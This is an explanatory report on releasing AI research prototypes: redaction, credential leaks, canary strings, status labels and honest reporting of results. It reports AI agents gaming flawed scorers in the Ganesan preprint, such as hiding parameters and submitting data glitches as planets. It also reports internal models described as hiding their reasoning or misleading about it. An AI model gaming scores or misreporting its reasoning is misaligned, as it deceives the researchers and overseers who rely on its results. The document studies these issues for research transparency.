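Vetted access would remedy many of these problems. Approved researchers could inspect the code and data, perhaps repeat the experiment, and report whether the results held up. There is no public sign that the process has opened. According to the June paper, the university was still establishing it. Neither the university's own article about the study nor The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, an October interview with Papernot by the news agency AFP, mentions it. The process may be operating without publicity, but a researcher who wanted to apply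 would have little information beyond the promise in the paper.

In that interview Papernot complains that academics learn only what AI developers choose to release about security incidents, so they must spend time understanding a threat before they can work on defences. Researchers outside his team have much the same problem with the worm. Guan and colleagues say they had to design new institutional processes for their research, and they call for shared standards on redaction and access. Seven years earlier, OpenAI's team had asked for better arrangements for sharing models, but the Toronto team still had to build its own.

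### Models that stay inside the company

Some AI developers are now considering whether to release their most capable models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported on debates inside the two companies, citing more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people in the debate wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

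An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

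Anthropic's point applies equally to redaction, gates and staged release, since none of them limits what a model does on its developer's own machines. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. Withholding those models from the public did not protect the platform, so a company still has safety work to do after it decides to withhold a model. Releasing a model that its developer can't control would add the risk of misuse to the existing danger.

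Secrecy also makes it almost impossible for outsiders to settle the dispute, because they can't test the models that alarmed the employees or inspect the safeguards that the companies describe. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, US Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Their testimony would help, but it would not replace independent testing.

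As a compromise, developers could offer their most capable models only through limited products. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* lists business, scientific and mathematical applications as possibilities. Developers can also publish a model's output without releasing the model. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check such a proof without access to the model, although they can't learn from it how much help the model had or how it behaved along the way. Most claims about AI systems, including Whittle's score, are harder to check without access to the system.

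Independent testers could examine more than the output. Two months before the Axios report, Papernot proposed that universities act as a "transparency bridge" by checking new models for cybersecurity threats before public release (Pinto, 2026, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*). That would probably help with models that companies intend to release. For a model that a company keeps to itself, the company would have to let testers begin before employees start using it.

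## How is private material kept out of a public release?

A group that has decided what to publish still has to keep other material out of the release. Researchers often keep passwords, test questions, private messages and unfinished ideas in the same folders as their code, and a release usually starts from those folders.

### Six kinds of private material

The reason something is private determines how a group should handle it before a release and what the group can do after a mistake.

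| Kind | Why it is private | Before the release | If it gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Anyone who holds one can act as its owner | Remove them and let users supply their own | Revoke them |
| Personal data | It concerns people who may not have agreed to publication | Remove it or get consent | Take down what you can and tell the people affected |
| Other people's licensed work | The group may have no right to distribute it | Get permission or link to the original | Withdraw it and link to the original |
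| Hidden test data | Scores mean less once a model has seen the answers | Store it separately and publish only the results | Write new test items |
| Hazardous detail | It could help someone do harm | Ask outsiders to review it | Warn the people who can prepare a defence |
| Commercial information | Competitors could use it | Ask its owner what may go out | Ask for the removal of copies |

Credentials are the easiest private material to deal with, because readers have no use for them and a revoked key is harmless even if copies remain. Removing hidden tests or hazardous detail, however, takes away something readers could have used to check the work. Licensed work may already be public, so a search for secrets won't find it. A single log can contain several of these kinds of material.

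### Two accidental releases

In July 2020 a Microsoft researcher used the code-hosting site GitHub to share a link for downloading image-recognition models from Microsoft's cloud storage. The link's access token opened the entire storage account instead of only the models.

Microsoft (2023) reported that the account also held backups of two former employees' workstations and their internal messages with colleagues. The security company Wiz found the problem and told Microsoft on 22 June 2023. Microsoft shut off access within two days and said the link had exposed no customer data.

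The 38-terabyte figure comes from Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Wiz found passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 messages from 359 Microsoft employees. The token also let anyone change or delete files, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in models that other researchers were downloading. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported that anyone had done this.

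Microsoft had at least two chances to catch the mistake. The token expired in October 2021, and somebody extended it to 2051. Microsoft's scanner also found the link, but Microsoft wrongly marked it as a false alarm. Microsoft now recommends that such links last an hour or less, which is hard to apply to a permanent public download. Wiz's advice to keep public files in a separate storage account suits a research release better, because an overly broad link then exposes only files meant for the public.

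Anthropic had a similar accident on 31 March 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent, which it distributes as a package on npm, a public software registry. One version included a source map, a file developers use to trace compressed code back to the readable original. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it leaked 512,000 lines of Claude Code source code*, the map pointed to an archive of the original code in Anthropic's cloud storage. The Hacker News (2026) put the leak at nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said the leak exposed no customer data or credentials.

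That version is no longer available for download, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that people had copied the code to several public repositories within hours. Anthropic could have revoked a leaked key, but it had no way to undo revealing to competitors how its harness worked. Days earlier, Fortune had reported that the company had left nearly 3,000 other files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model.

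In both accidents, the published files contained links to private material stored elsewhere. A reviewer who read the files without following the links would probably have missed it.

Keys can also leak when nobody intends to release anything. Krebs on Security's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (2026) describes a contractor for the US government's cybersecurity agency who put government cloud keys in a GitHub repository. A specialist quoted in the article suspected the contractor was using GitHub to copy files between a work laptop and a home computer.

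### How often credentials leak

In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) searched 972,546 public AI applications on three hosting platforms. They found 3,418 different keys and tokens in 4,846 applications, or about 0.5% of the total. Most of these applications were on Hugging Face, even though the platform had introduced automatic scanning for secrets (Hugging Face, 2024). Some developers had inherited leaked secrets from other applications. For example, an official application from the hosting company Replicate contained one of its team's tokens, and the same token appeared in 76 other applications.

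Gu and colleagues also flagged 936 applications whose public logs seemed to reveal keys, even though the developers had followed the official advice on storing them. They checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, so probably about 175 of the 936 leaked keys.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates in *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild*. They detected secrets in 24.78% of 4,280 popular GitHub repositories and 7.47% of 668,847 packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The GitHub repositories averaged about 720 files each, which gave their owners many chances to make a mistake. A detected secret may also be old or fake. Zhou and colleagues sent 3,906 warnings and received 205 replies, only 12 of which confirmed a valid secret.

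Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports a search for leaked credentials in public datasets. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, which makes software for finding such credentials, checked each key with the service that had issued it. It found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets, less than 1% of the datasets it scanned. Most belonged to strangers, and the datasets' publishers had collected them along with public code and web pages.

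Totals for the whole of GitHub are less reliable. GitGuardian, another scanning company, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code changes in 2025 and calls this a 34% increase. But *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes GitGuardian's earlier count for 2024 as 23.77 million, which would make the increase about 21%. GitGuardian has presumably revised its method or its 2024 figure. GitHub itself reported more than 39 million leaked secrets for 2024. Both companies find that the problem is large, but their totals depend on what their scanners look for and where.

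Coding agents may be making leaks of keys and other secrets more common. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. But people who use agents may work on projects with more keys, so the agents aren't necessarily the cause.

### Why deleting a key is not enough

Most programmers manage their code with Git, which keeps every saved version of a project. A file deleted from the latest version therefore remains in the earlier ones. Anyone who downloads the repository normally gets this history too, and can find the deleted file with a simple command.

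The owner can rewrite the history to remove the file, but GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that copies may remain in other people's downloads, cached pages, proposed changes and forks, which are linked copies that other users make. According to GitGuardian, GitHub stores a repository and its forks together, so a version the owner deletes from one can remain visible through another. Leon found in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that this could expose data even from private repositories.

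People search for these leftovers because they are easy to find. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov describes searching versions that developers had tried to erase since 2020 and finding secrets worth $25,000 in rewards for reporting security flaws. Rewriting history can even help such a search. GitHub warns that someone with an older copy can compare it with the new history and see what the owner removed.

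GitHub advises owners to revoke an exposed key before doing anything else, so that the service that issued it stops accepting it. Rewriting the repository's history may then be unnecessary.

Many developers leave leaked secrets working even after being warned. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* tracked more than 22,000 working secrets on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket. The company warned users and the services involved, but 80.9% of the secrets still worked six months later. It found that 63.7% of developers had not tried to fix the problem, while the owners of 33% of the repositories with live secrets had only overwritten the file.

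Delay in dealing with a leaked key is risky because other people also scan public repositories for keys. Truffle Security put decoy keys in one public repository on each of three sites and counted how often anyone tried them. There were 43 attempts on GitHub in the first hour, two on GitLab, and none on Bitbucket in 48 hours. One repository per site is too few for a reliable comparison, but the GitHub result shows that an owner can't count on having a few hours to fix a leak.

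A key may also be recoverable after every file that contained it has been deleted. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers recovered keys from three language models and found copies of each key in public code. The researchers didn't test whether the keys still worked, but a revoked key would have been useless to them.

### A release procedure

The following steps combine advice from GitHub, Wiz and Truffle Security with precautions against the accidents above.

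1. Make an inventory of everything that users will receive, including packages, logs and files they download from elsewhere. Follow each link and check what else it opens.
2. Classify each item by the six kinds of private material. If nobody knows where a file came from, keep it private until somebody finds out.
3. Write an allow-list, which names the files that may go out. Everything else stays private. A list of files to exclude is riskier because a forgotten file gets published. If someone forgets a file on an allow-list, the program may break, but the group can add the file later.
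4. Copy the listed files into a new, empty repository. Don't copy the old history, and don't simply switch the private repository to public.
5. Run an automatic scanner on the new repository and on the finished package. Gu and colleagues found hundreds of tokens in container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.
6. Test the release on a clean machine that has none of the group's files, keys or settings, following only the public instructions. A failure often means that the program depends on something private.
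7. Ask a second person to approve the release. This person should compare the finished package with the allow-list and review any scanner warnings that the first person dismissed.
8. Publish a note that lists what the group withheld and why, so readers know which claims they can't check. The note should describe hazardous material only in general terms.

Scanning can't replace the human checks. Zhou and colleagues tested Gitleaks, a popular scanner, and found that only 26.60% of its warnings were correct. Someone who has just read several false alarms may well dismiss a real one. The team's own tool gave correct warnings 91.18% of the time but missed about 18% of the secrets in the test. Scanners of this kind look for credentials, so they won't detect a hidden test question or a borrowed file.

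The new repository omits the record of how the work developed. This hardly matters for most software, but in a self-modifying experiment the sequence of versions is part of the result, so the group should export those versions as ordinary files and check them for private material like the rest of the release.

### Test items and canary strings

Hidden test items can reach a model's training data without anyone intending to cheat. A researcher publishes them in a repository, an appendix or a log. A program that collects web pages or public code copies them into a large dataset, and other people build new datasets from that one. A model trained on any of these datasets may reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem.

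Ayrey's study of leaked keys describes one that someone pasted into a ChatGPT conversation. A research project included the conversation in a public collection, and the key ended up in 1,131 datasets. A test question pasted into a chatbot could spread the same way.

Developers' efforts to improve training data can increase the problem. They often score documents for quality and keep only the best, and test questions tend to score well because they are clear and informative. *Gaperon* (2025) examines what happens when a developer keeps the top 5% of documents. If a test item is in that group, it now belongs to a collection one-twentieth the original size, so the chance of meeting it in any batch of training data rises by a factor of

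1 / 0.05 = 20.

*Gaperon* reports an increase of about this size for a filter used in training OLMo 2, an open language model. A filter the Gaperon team built did not noticeably favour test items.

A canary string, a long, unique marker that researchers put in their test files, is a partial defence. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. If a model later reproduces the marker, it probably trained on at least one such document. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) gives BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, as an example of a test set with a canary string.

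The same paper points out that the method works only if developers know about the marker and choose to act on it. A developer who wants a higher score can ignore it. The marker also protects only text that includes it, so a log that quotes a question without the marker will pass through the filter. A model's failure to reproduce the string is weak evidence that it never saw the questions, because it may have learned them without memorising the string. A model may also reproduce the string without having seen the questions if somebody has printed the marker in an article about canary strings.

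Canary strings are useful for test items that a group has decided to publish, but they don't make it safe to publish items that must stay hidden. Once those items are public, the group can only replace them.

### Releasing Whittle

The Whittle group should first revoke the cloud key that its researcher saved in the first week, then check the cloud account's records for anyone else's activity. The repository has been private, but everybody who worked on the project may have a copy of its history. With the key revoked, the group can prepare the release without hurrying.

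| Item | Problem | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | The old history contains the key | Copies the approved files into a new repository |
| The 40 rounds of changes | They may exist only in the old history | Exports each version to a numbered folder and scans it |
| Logs | They quote hidden tasks and contain researchers' usernames | Replaces the tasks with numbers and removes the usernames |
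| The 100 hidden tasks | The group wants to use them again | Publishes five new examples with a canary string and keeps the original tasks private |
| Final agent | Its tools may contain text from hidden tasks, and outsiders are worried about misuse | Searches its code, and leaves it off the allow-list until the group decides about the risk |

The logs will take the most work to clean. A simple search can find a task that Whittle quoted word for word but will miss one that the model summarised or broke into pieces. The group should search for distinctive phrases from each task and have somebody read a sample of the cleaned logs. If hidden material keeps turning up, it would be safer to withhold the model's raw text and publish a table of each round's changes and results.

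Keys can appear in the logs as well. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), which examines add-on instructions and code for agents, credentials can leak through printed output and plain-language instructions, which existing scanners don't cover. The Whittle group knows its own keys, so it can search for them exactly, which a general scanner can't do. It should run that search on a private machine and keep the list of keys out of the release.

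The group no longer fully controls its hidden tasks, because Whittle sent them to a commercial model during the experiment. The group should check whether the provider's terms allow training on customers' requests, and mention this if they reuse the tasks to test a later model from the same provider.

Before publishing, a colleague who didn't work on Whittle should install the release on a clean machine and run it on the five example tasks with a separate account for the commercial model. The public note could then be quite short:

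> We have withheld our 100 test tasks so that we can reuse them, and replaced their text in the logs with task numbers. The five example tasks are new and did not contribute to the reported scores. We removed usernames from the logs to protect privacy. We have not yet released the final agent because we are still considering the risk of misuse. Readers can inspect and run the starting agent, but they cannot check the final score of 45.

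## What should the documentation say about a prototype's status and results?

The Whittle group's public note lists what the group withheld. Someone who downloads the starting agent will also want to know how finished it is, how far to trust the scores and whether it is safe to run. Many groups provide a status label, a short statement of how mature, tested and maintained an artefact is. The label is often a single word such as "experimental", which a reader could interpret in five different ways.

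| Statement | What the reader wants to know | Where groups usually put it |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | How finished is the software? | Readiness levels, development classifiers |
| Strength of evidence | How well do the tests support the reported result? | Model cards, datasheets |
| Maintenance | Will anybody fix it? | Status badges and markers |
| Permitted use | What may I do with it? | Licences, use policies |
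| Safe conditions | What must I set up before I run it? | No usual place |

A prototype can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, a finished program may have no one left to maintain it, and untidy code can produce a sound result.

### Maturity and maintenance

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a readiness scale for machine learning, adapted from the kind that Hasselbring and colleagues apply to research software. The levels run from 0, where researchers have little more than an idea, to 9, where people use the system and its makers monitor it. Each level ends with a review.

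At level 1, researchers run small experiments with code that may be "quick and dirty". Lavin and colleagues discourage full test coverage at this stage but still expect other researchers to review the experiments for rigour. At level 2, researchers test the idea in a simulated setting. At level 3, the code has tests and adequate documentation, though its programmers expect to rewrite or scrap it later. At level 4, the technology is demonstrated on real data, and by level 6 the code is good enough for a product.

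A status label should name its scale, because the same number can mean different things on different scales. For example, level 6 means a beta version on the scale that Hasselbring and colleagues use.

Lavin and colleagues give a system the level of its least mature part. Whittle runs on a finished commercial model, but the group's own harness has completed only one experiment, on test tasks, so Whittle is at about level 2.

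Lavin and colleagues also recommend a "TRL Card", a summary that a team updates as the technology matures. Their example, for a level 4 tool that examines brain tissue, gives an accuracy above 0.97 on the five main types of brain cancer. It also lists limits that would be much more informative to a hospital than the level number: a human expert must take part, the tool hasn't been validated for other diseases, and a change of imaging equipment requires full retraining.

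Simpler labels are easier to apply, but readers are more likely to misread them. The Python Package Index (PyPI) offers seven "development status" classifiers: Planning, Pre-Alpha, Alpha, Beta, Production/Stable, Mature and Inactive. The first six describe maturity and the last describes maintenance, so a reader who sees only "Inactive" can't tell whether the package ever worked. Authors also choose their own classifier. In *Development status documentation*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, the answer to a question about how "Alpha" is defined is that it typically means the features are incomplete, but each author decides.

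The classifiers also go out of date, because each one belongs to a single release (PyPI, 2025). A maintainer who wants to stop work therefore has to publish another release to announce it, and people who stay on an older release may never see the change.

PyPI introduced project status markers to deal with this. A marker covers the whole project, and installation programs can read it. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* defines four:

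- Active projects accept new releases.
- Archived projects expect no more updates and accept no new releases, but people can still download the old ones.
- Quarantined projects are generally unsafe, for example because they contain malware, and nobody can download them.
- Deprecated projects are obsolete, though they can still accept releases.

In August 2025 PyPI supported all of these status markers except "deprecated". A project with no stated status counts as active, so an abandoned prototype stays active until somebody changes its status. This is a problem for research code, which people often abandon without telling anyone. Installers may warn users about statuses other than active but don't have to.

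Repostatus, a set of badges for code repositories, separates a project's maturity from its maintenance. According to its *Lifecycle* page, every project begins as a "Concept" and becomes a "WIP", or work in progress, when serious work starts. If work stops before there is a stable version, the project is "Suspended" or "Abandoned". A stable project is "Active", "Inactive" or "Unsupported". The difference between "Abandoned" and "Unsupported" matters to a newcomer because only the unsupported project reached a usable state. Whittle is probably still a "Concept", which also covers demonstrations and proofs of concept.

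### Model cards and datasheets

None of these labels shows whether a result is true, though model cards come closer. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. The record has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

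Mitchell and colleagues were responding to errors that people discovered only after commercial systems were in use. Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software failed to detect her face, and later helped show that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. An average score can hide such failures, so a model card reports results separately for different groups and conditions.

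For a coding agent, the conditions might be the programming language or the size of the program. Suppose half of Whittle's 100 test tasks come from small programs and half from large ones, and its score rose from 20 to 35 on the small programs but stayed at 10 on the large ones. The overall rise from 30 to 45 is accurate, but someone with a large program would have no reason to expect any benefit.

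A card should also name uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea from warning labels on food and toys, and one of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". A user can follow that warning without knowing how the model works.

The format doesn't fit Whittle perfectly, because the group trained no model and doesn't know what data the commercial one learned from. Mitchell and colleagues allow developers to adapt the sections, so the group could replace the training data section with the exact version of the commercial model, since a different version might produce different scores. Lavin and colleagues think a card may be enough for a basic image classifier, but too simple for language models in settings where errors have serious consequences.

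Datasheets do a similar job for data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Its questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, recommended uses, distribution and maintenance, and are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans, and oppose automating the process of answering them because it would remove the need to think.

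*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a registry accept a training dataset only if it has a datasheet. It also recommends that the datasheet explain decisions such as how missing values were filled in, so that the next user doesn't have to work them out.

A datasheet is especially useful for data that a group can't publish. Gebru and colleagues say that researchers can use one to reconstruct a dataset they have never seen. The Whittle group could describe where its hidden tasks came from, how it chose them and how hard they are, so that another group could write a comparable set. But Gebru and colleagues don't offer datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains, so readers would still have to trust the group's description.

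Neither format has a section on what to set up before running a program that can delete files or spend money. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes a few extra security questions for datasheets, which already cover some of the relevant information, but those questions concern the data. An agent's documentation also has to cover what the agent can do to the machine it runs on.

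### Notices in use

The software company Salesforce has a general disclaimer for its AI models, data and code. In *Update README.md*, akhileshgotmare proposed adding it to one model's page. In the disclaimer, Salesforce describes the release as "for research purposes only in support of an academic paper", says it has not designed or evaluated its work for every possible use, and recommends that users check accuracy, safety and fairness before deploying the model.

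It is hard to tell which of the five statements this disclaimer is. "For research purposes only" sounds like a limit on permitted use, but the advice about deployment is for people who will go further than research. The same page lists a BSD licence, which allows commercial use. The disclaimer probably means Salesforce tested the model only as far as the paper required. If so, a list of those tests would have been more helpful.

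Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024) are clearer about what users may do. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, provides its models and other tools for research and education, and forbids uses such as fraud, spam, malicious code and political campaigning. The bans don't apply to work done solely for scientific research, so a security researcher may study how a model writes malicious code. The guidelines refer readers to each model's card for its limitations, which sensibly keeps the rules for using a model separate from the evidence about it.

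OpenAI has used short status lines to tell users what maintenance to expect. The README for Baselines, its collection of reinforcement-learning programs, begins "Status: Maintenance (expect bug fixes and minor updates)" in the copy held by the software index ecosyste.ms. OpenAI used the same line for Gym, a toolkit for testing such programs.

But the status line has no date, so readers can't tell from it whether it is still accurate. The Farama Foundation, which develops Gym's successor, writes that OpenAI's maintenance gradually declined until Gym was "wholly unmaintained" in late 2020. It isn't clear whether the line was still up by then, but if it was, a reader could have expected bug fixes that nobody was writing.

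The word "maintenance" also varies in meaning. In OpenAI's label, it meant that somebody would fix bugs. The package page for *Stable Baselines*, an improved version of OpenAI's Baselines, says the package is "in maintenance mode" and asks people to use its successor instead.

### Reporting results

Whittle's final score of 45 needs more explanation than a label can give. Chance affects it in at least two ways. One is the choice of tasks. If the group's 100 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error of the score is

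√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about twice that in each direction, so Whittle might solve anywhere from 35% to 55% of such tasks.

Chance also affects the experiment itself. Whittle's early edits influence its later ones, so a second run of 40 rounds might produce a quite different agent. The formula leaves out this variation, and more test tasks wouldn't reveal it. To measure it, the group would have to repeat the whole experiment and report the spread of the final scores. If it can't, it should state that it ran the experiment only once.

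*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how a result came about. It describes a research agent that works on problems whose answers a program can check and that can propose changes to its own harness. The October 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed. Its sole author also built the system, operated it and checked its results, so the account warrants some caution.

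He reports the outcome of all 104 recorded runs on his first fourteen problems. Each run was an attempt to improve an earlier solution.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scored higher than the earlier solution | 39 | 37.5% |
| Matched it | 58 | 55.8% |
| Scored lower | 2 | 1.9% |
| Produced no valid solution | 5 | 4.8% |

Another three runs were lost before they could be scored. Ganesan writes that seven in ten runs failed to beat the earlier solution, but the figure in his table is 62.5%. It rises to 70% only if eight runs are excluded because some or all of their gain came from faulty scoring. Because he published the counts, readers can find the discrepancy and its likely cause.

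The preprint gives less information about how much the results vary. Ganesan used one model for these runs, held one to three sessions per problem and did not repeat sessions with different random seeds. He acknowledges these limits and says he chose several problems because they looked suitable for the method. Readers therefore can't use the success rate to predict how the system would do on other problems.

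A low reported cost for a discovery can also be misleading if a skilled person spent days preparing the problem. The abstract gives about $180 in model charges for the fourteen problems, $11 for a chip design and $27.42 for three fully autonomous runs. These add up to about $218, which excludes rented computing, some unrecorded charges and Ganesan's own time.

#### What the operator did

For each of the fourteen problems, Ganesan chose the question, wrote the checking program and the starting solution, and updated the agents' notes between sessions, with help from an AI coding assistant. He also rewrote the agents' list of search strategies by hand three times. On one quantum computing problem, the first session found nothing, but after he replaced the strategies, the next session improved on the published record.

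The system tried to change its own harness by writing four pieces of advice for future runs. The advice raised its score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, and the system's automatic checks rejected it. All of the reported discoveries came from the original harness and Ganesan's changes to it. He calls the system "self-improving" but writes that he has no evidence yet that it improves itself on these problems. If he had not described his own changes, readers would probably have credited them to the system.

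#### When the score was wrong

Ganesan reports four incidents in which agents exploited a flaw in the scoring:

- One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent moved four of the network's parameters into ordinary program code, where the scorer didn't count them, and claimed a network with one parameter. The true number was five.
- In a quantum-coding problem, partial credit for near misses let an unconfirmed answer outscore a confirmed one.
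- In a search for planets, which show up as small dips in a star's light, agents submitted glitches in the data. Some were supposed dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star can't lose more than all of its light.
- After Ganesan tightened the planet rules, an agent noticed that certain weak claims still earned unlimited credit, and submitted 279 of them.

In two of the four incidents, the agents had described the exploit in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Reading a system's logs is therefore an easy way to look for gaming. He saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape from a sandbox, but he didn't search the records systematically, and he describes this only as an absence of observed incidents.

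Another error came from the scoring rule itself. In one of the autonomous runs, an agent chose the problem of sorting 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The record was 180. The agent wanted to give 186 comparisons a score of 0 and 175 a score of 1, but entered the two limits in the wrong order. For a solution with n comparisons, the scores were:

| n | Intended score, (186 − n) / 11 | Actual score, (n − 175) / 11 |
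|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1 |
| 180, the record | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179, a new record | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The system would have treated a new record as a worse result. Its final report covers only the highest-scoring solution, so the discovery might have gone unnoticed. In the actual run, the system found no valid solution with fewer than 180 comparisons.

Three automatic checks missed the mistake because none tested whether a better solution got a better score. They tested whether the scoring program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, and whether a separate program agreed about the final answer. Ganesan had made the same mistake on the chip design but caught it before any agent ran. He now recommends a check on known good and bad solutions.

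Outsiders can examine the solutions and checking programs that Ganesan has published for several results. He has not yet published the records of the autonomous runs, so we have only his account of the reversed score. He has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, though he may have missed others.

### A notice for Whittle

The Whittle group has to correct its draft paper's claim that the agent improved without human help, and should also disclose which code the agent wrote. *New guide* (Aragon, 2026) announces advice that researchers who use AI to write software should check the code, document the use of AI and remain responsible for the result.

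The group's notice could read as follows. Its new details are invented, like the rest of the example.

> We last checked this notice for Whittle, release 1, on 1 December 2026. **Contents:** Whittle is a coding agent that runs on a commercial language model and rewrites its own tools. This release includes the starting agent and edited logs, but not the final agent or our 100 test tasks. **Maturity:** This is research code with few automated tests, at level 2 of the machine-learning readiness scale by Lavin and colleagues. Whittle wrote the tool changes shown in the logs, and we have not reviewed all of them for bugs. **Results:** We ran the experiment once, for 40 rounds, and tested each version once. The starting agent solved 30 of 100 Python tasks and the final agent solved 45. The score rose from 20 to 35 on the 50 tasks from small programs and was 10 both times on the 50 from large programs.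 The choice of tasks alone makes the final score uncertain by about 10 points either way. We do not know how much a second experiment would differ. The settings file gives the exact version of the commercial model. **Human help:** In round 12, a researcher repaired Whittle's file editor. In round 27, another researcher discarded a version that kept repeating the same command and restarted from an older one. We did not record either event at the time, so we may have forgotten others. **Failures and gaming:** Fourteen of the 40 versions scored lower than the version before. We read the logs from ten rounds and found no attempt to cheat the scoring, but we have not checked the other 30. **Cost:** We spent $2,600 on the model and $400 on rented computers, not counting our own time. **Maintenance:** We will fix security flaws until 1 June 2027. After that, users should assume that nobody maintains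 Whittle unless this notice has a later date. **Permitted use:** The MIT licence allows commercial use, but the model provider's terms also apply. We advise against using Whittle on software that people depend on. **Running it safely:** Whittle can run commands and delete files, so it should run in a disposable virtual machine that can connect only to the model provider. It should have a model key with a spending limit, and no other passwords or private files. We have tested it only on Linux.

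The notice gives an end date for maintenance, so it will still be accurate in July even if the group forgets about it. This avoids the problem with OpenAI's line for Gym. Unlike the Salesforce disclaimer, the entry on permitted use separates what the licence allows from what the group advises.

Many visitors won't read the whole notice, so the group could put a Repostatus badge and the advice on running Whittle safely at the top of the page, with a link to the rest.

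### Do disclaimers only shift liability?

A sceptic could object that all such notices exist to protect the people who write them. A group publishes something it hasn't tested properly, adds a warning, and blames the user if anything goes wrong. Few users read warnings, so the notice doesn't make anybody safer.

This is a fair criticism of general disclaimers. No developer has evaluated its software for every possible use, so Salesforce's warning would be true of any model, however well it was tested. Ai2's advice never to rely on its tools' outputs without independent research has the same weakness. Users can't learn from either which uses are more dangerous.

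If a notice names the tested conditions, other people can check it and show where it is wrong. A researcher could run the starting agent in the recommended virtual machine and find that it doesn't work. A security specialist could report a flaw in March and see whether the group fixes it. Anybody who reads the other 30 rounds of logs might find cheating that the group missed.

Readers still have to take the score of 45 on trust, because the tasks and the final agent are private. Mistakes are also easier to catch in a precise notice, which may be one reason so many groups prefer a vague one. Journals and hosting platforms could discourage vagueness by asking every group for the same details.

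Even a good notice moves some responsibility to the user, which seems reasonable when the user knows more about the risk. The Whittle group can't know what is on a stranger's computer, but it does know how it tested Whittle and who repaired the file editor, and a disclaimer doesn't excuse leaving those facts out. If Whittle did damage from inside the recommended virtual machine, the group couldn't blame a user who had followed its instructions.

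## Do published prototypes meet these documentation standards?

Surveys suggest that most published prototypes do not meet these standards, but the surveys usually record whether developers have made a statement and seldom test whether it is true. The Whittle group's draft paper, for example, falsely claimed that the agent improved without human help. Someone checking for a statement about human involvement would have marked that part complete, while a group that wrote nothing would have lost a point. The false statement is worse, because readers who notice that a statement is missing know to ask about it.

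### What model cards leave out

In the largest survey, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, so the data are old. They found model cards in 32,111 (42.8%), though their main text gives the share as 44.2%. But the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The team then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

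| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they trained a model than how well it worked or where it failed. Popular models had better model cards, but more than half of the cards for the top 100 had no evaluation section.

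Even these figures may overstate how well prototypes are documented, because a section can exist without containing much. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results such as accuracy scores. About 85% of the environmental sections matched text that automatic training tools insert, so the presence of such a section shows little about how much care the developer took. The figures could also be too low in places, because a keyword search can miss a limitation that a developer described in unexpected words.

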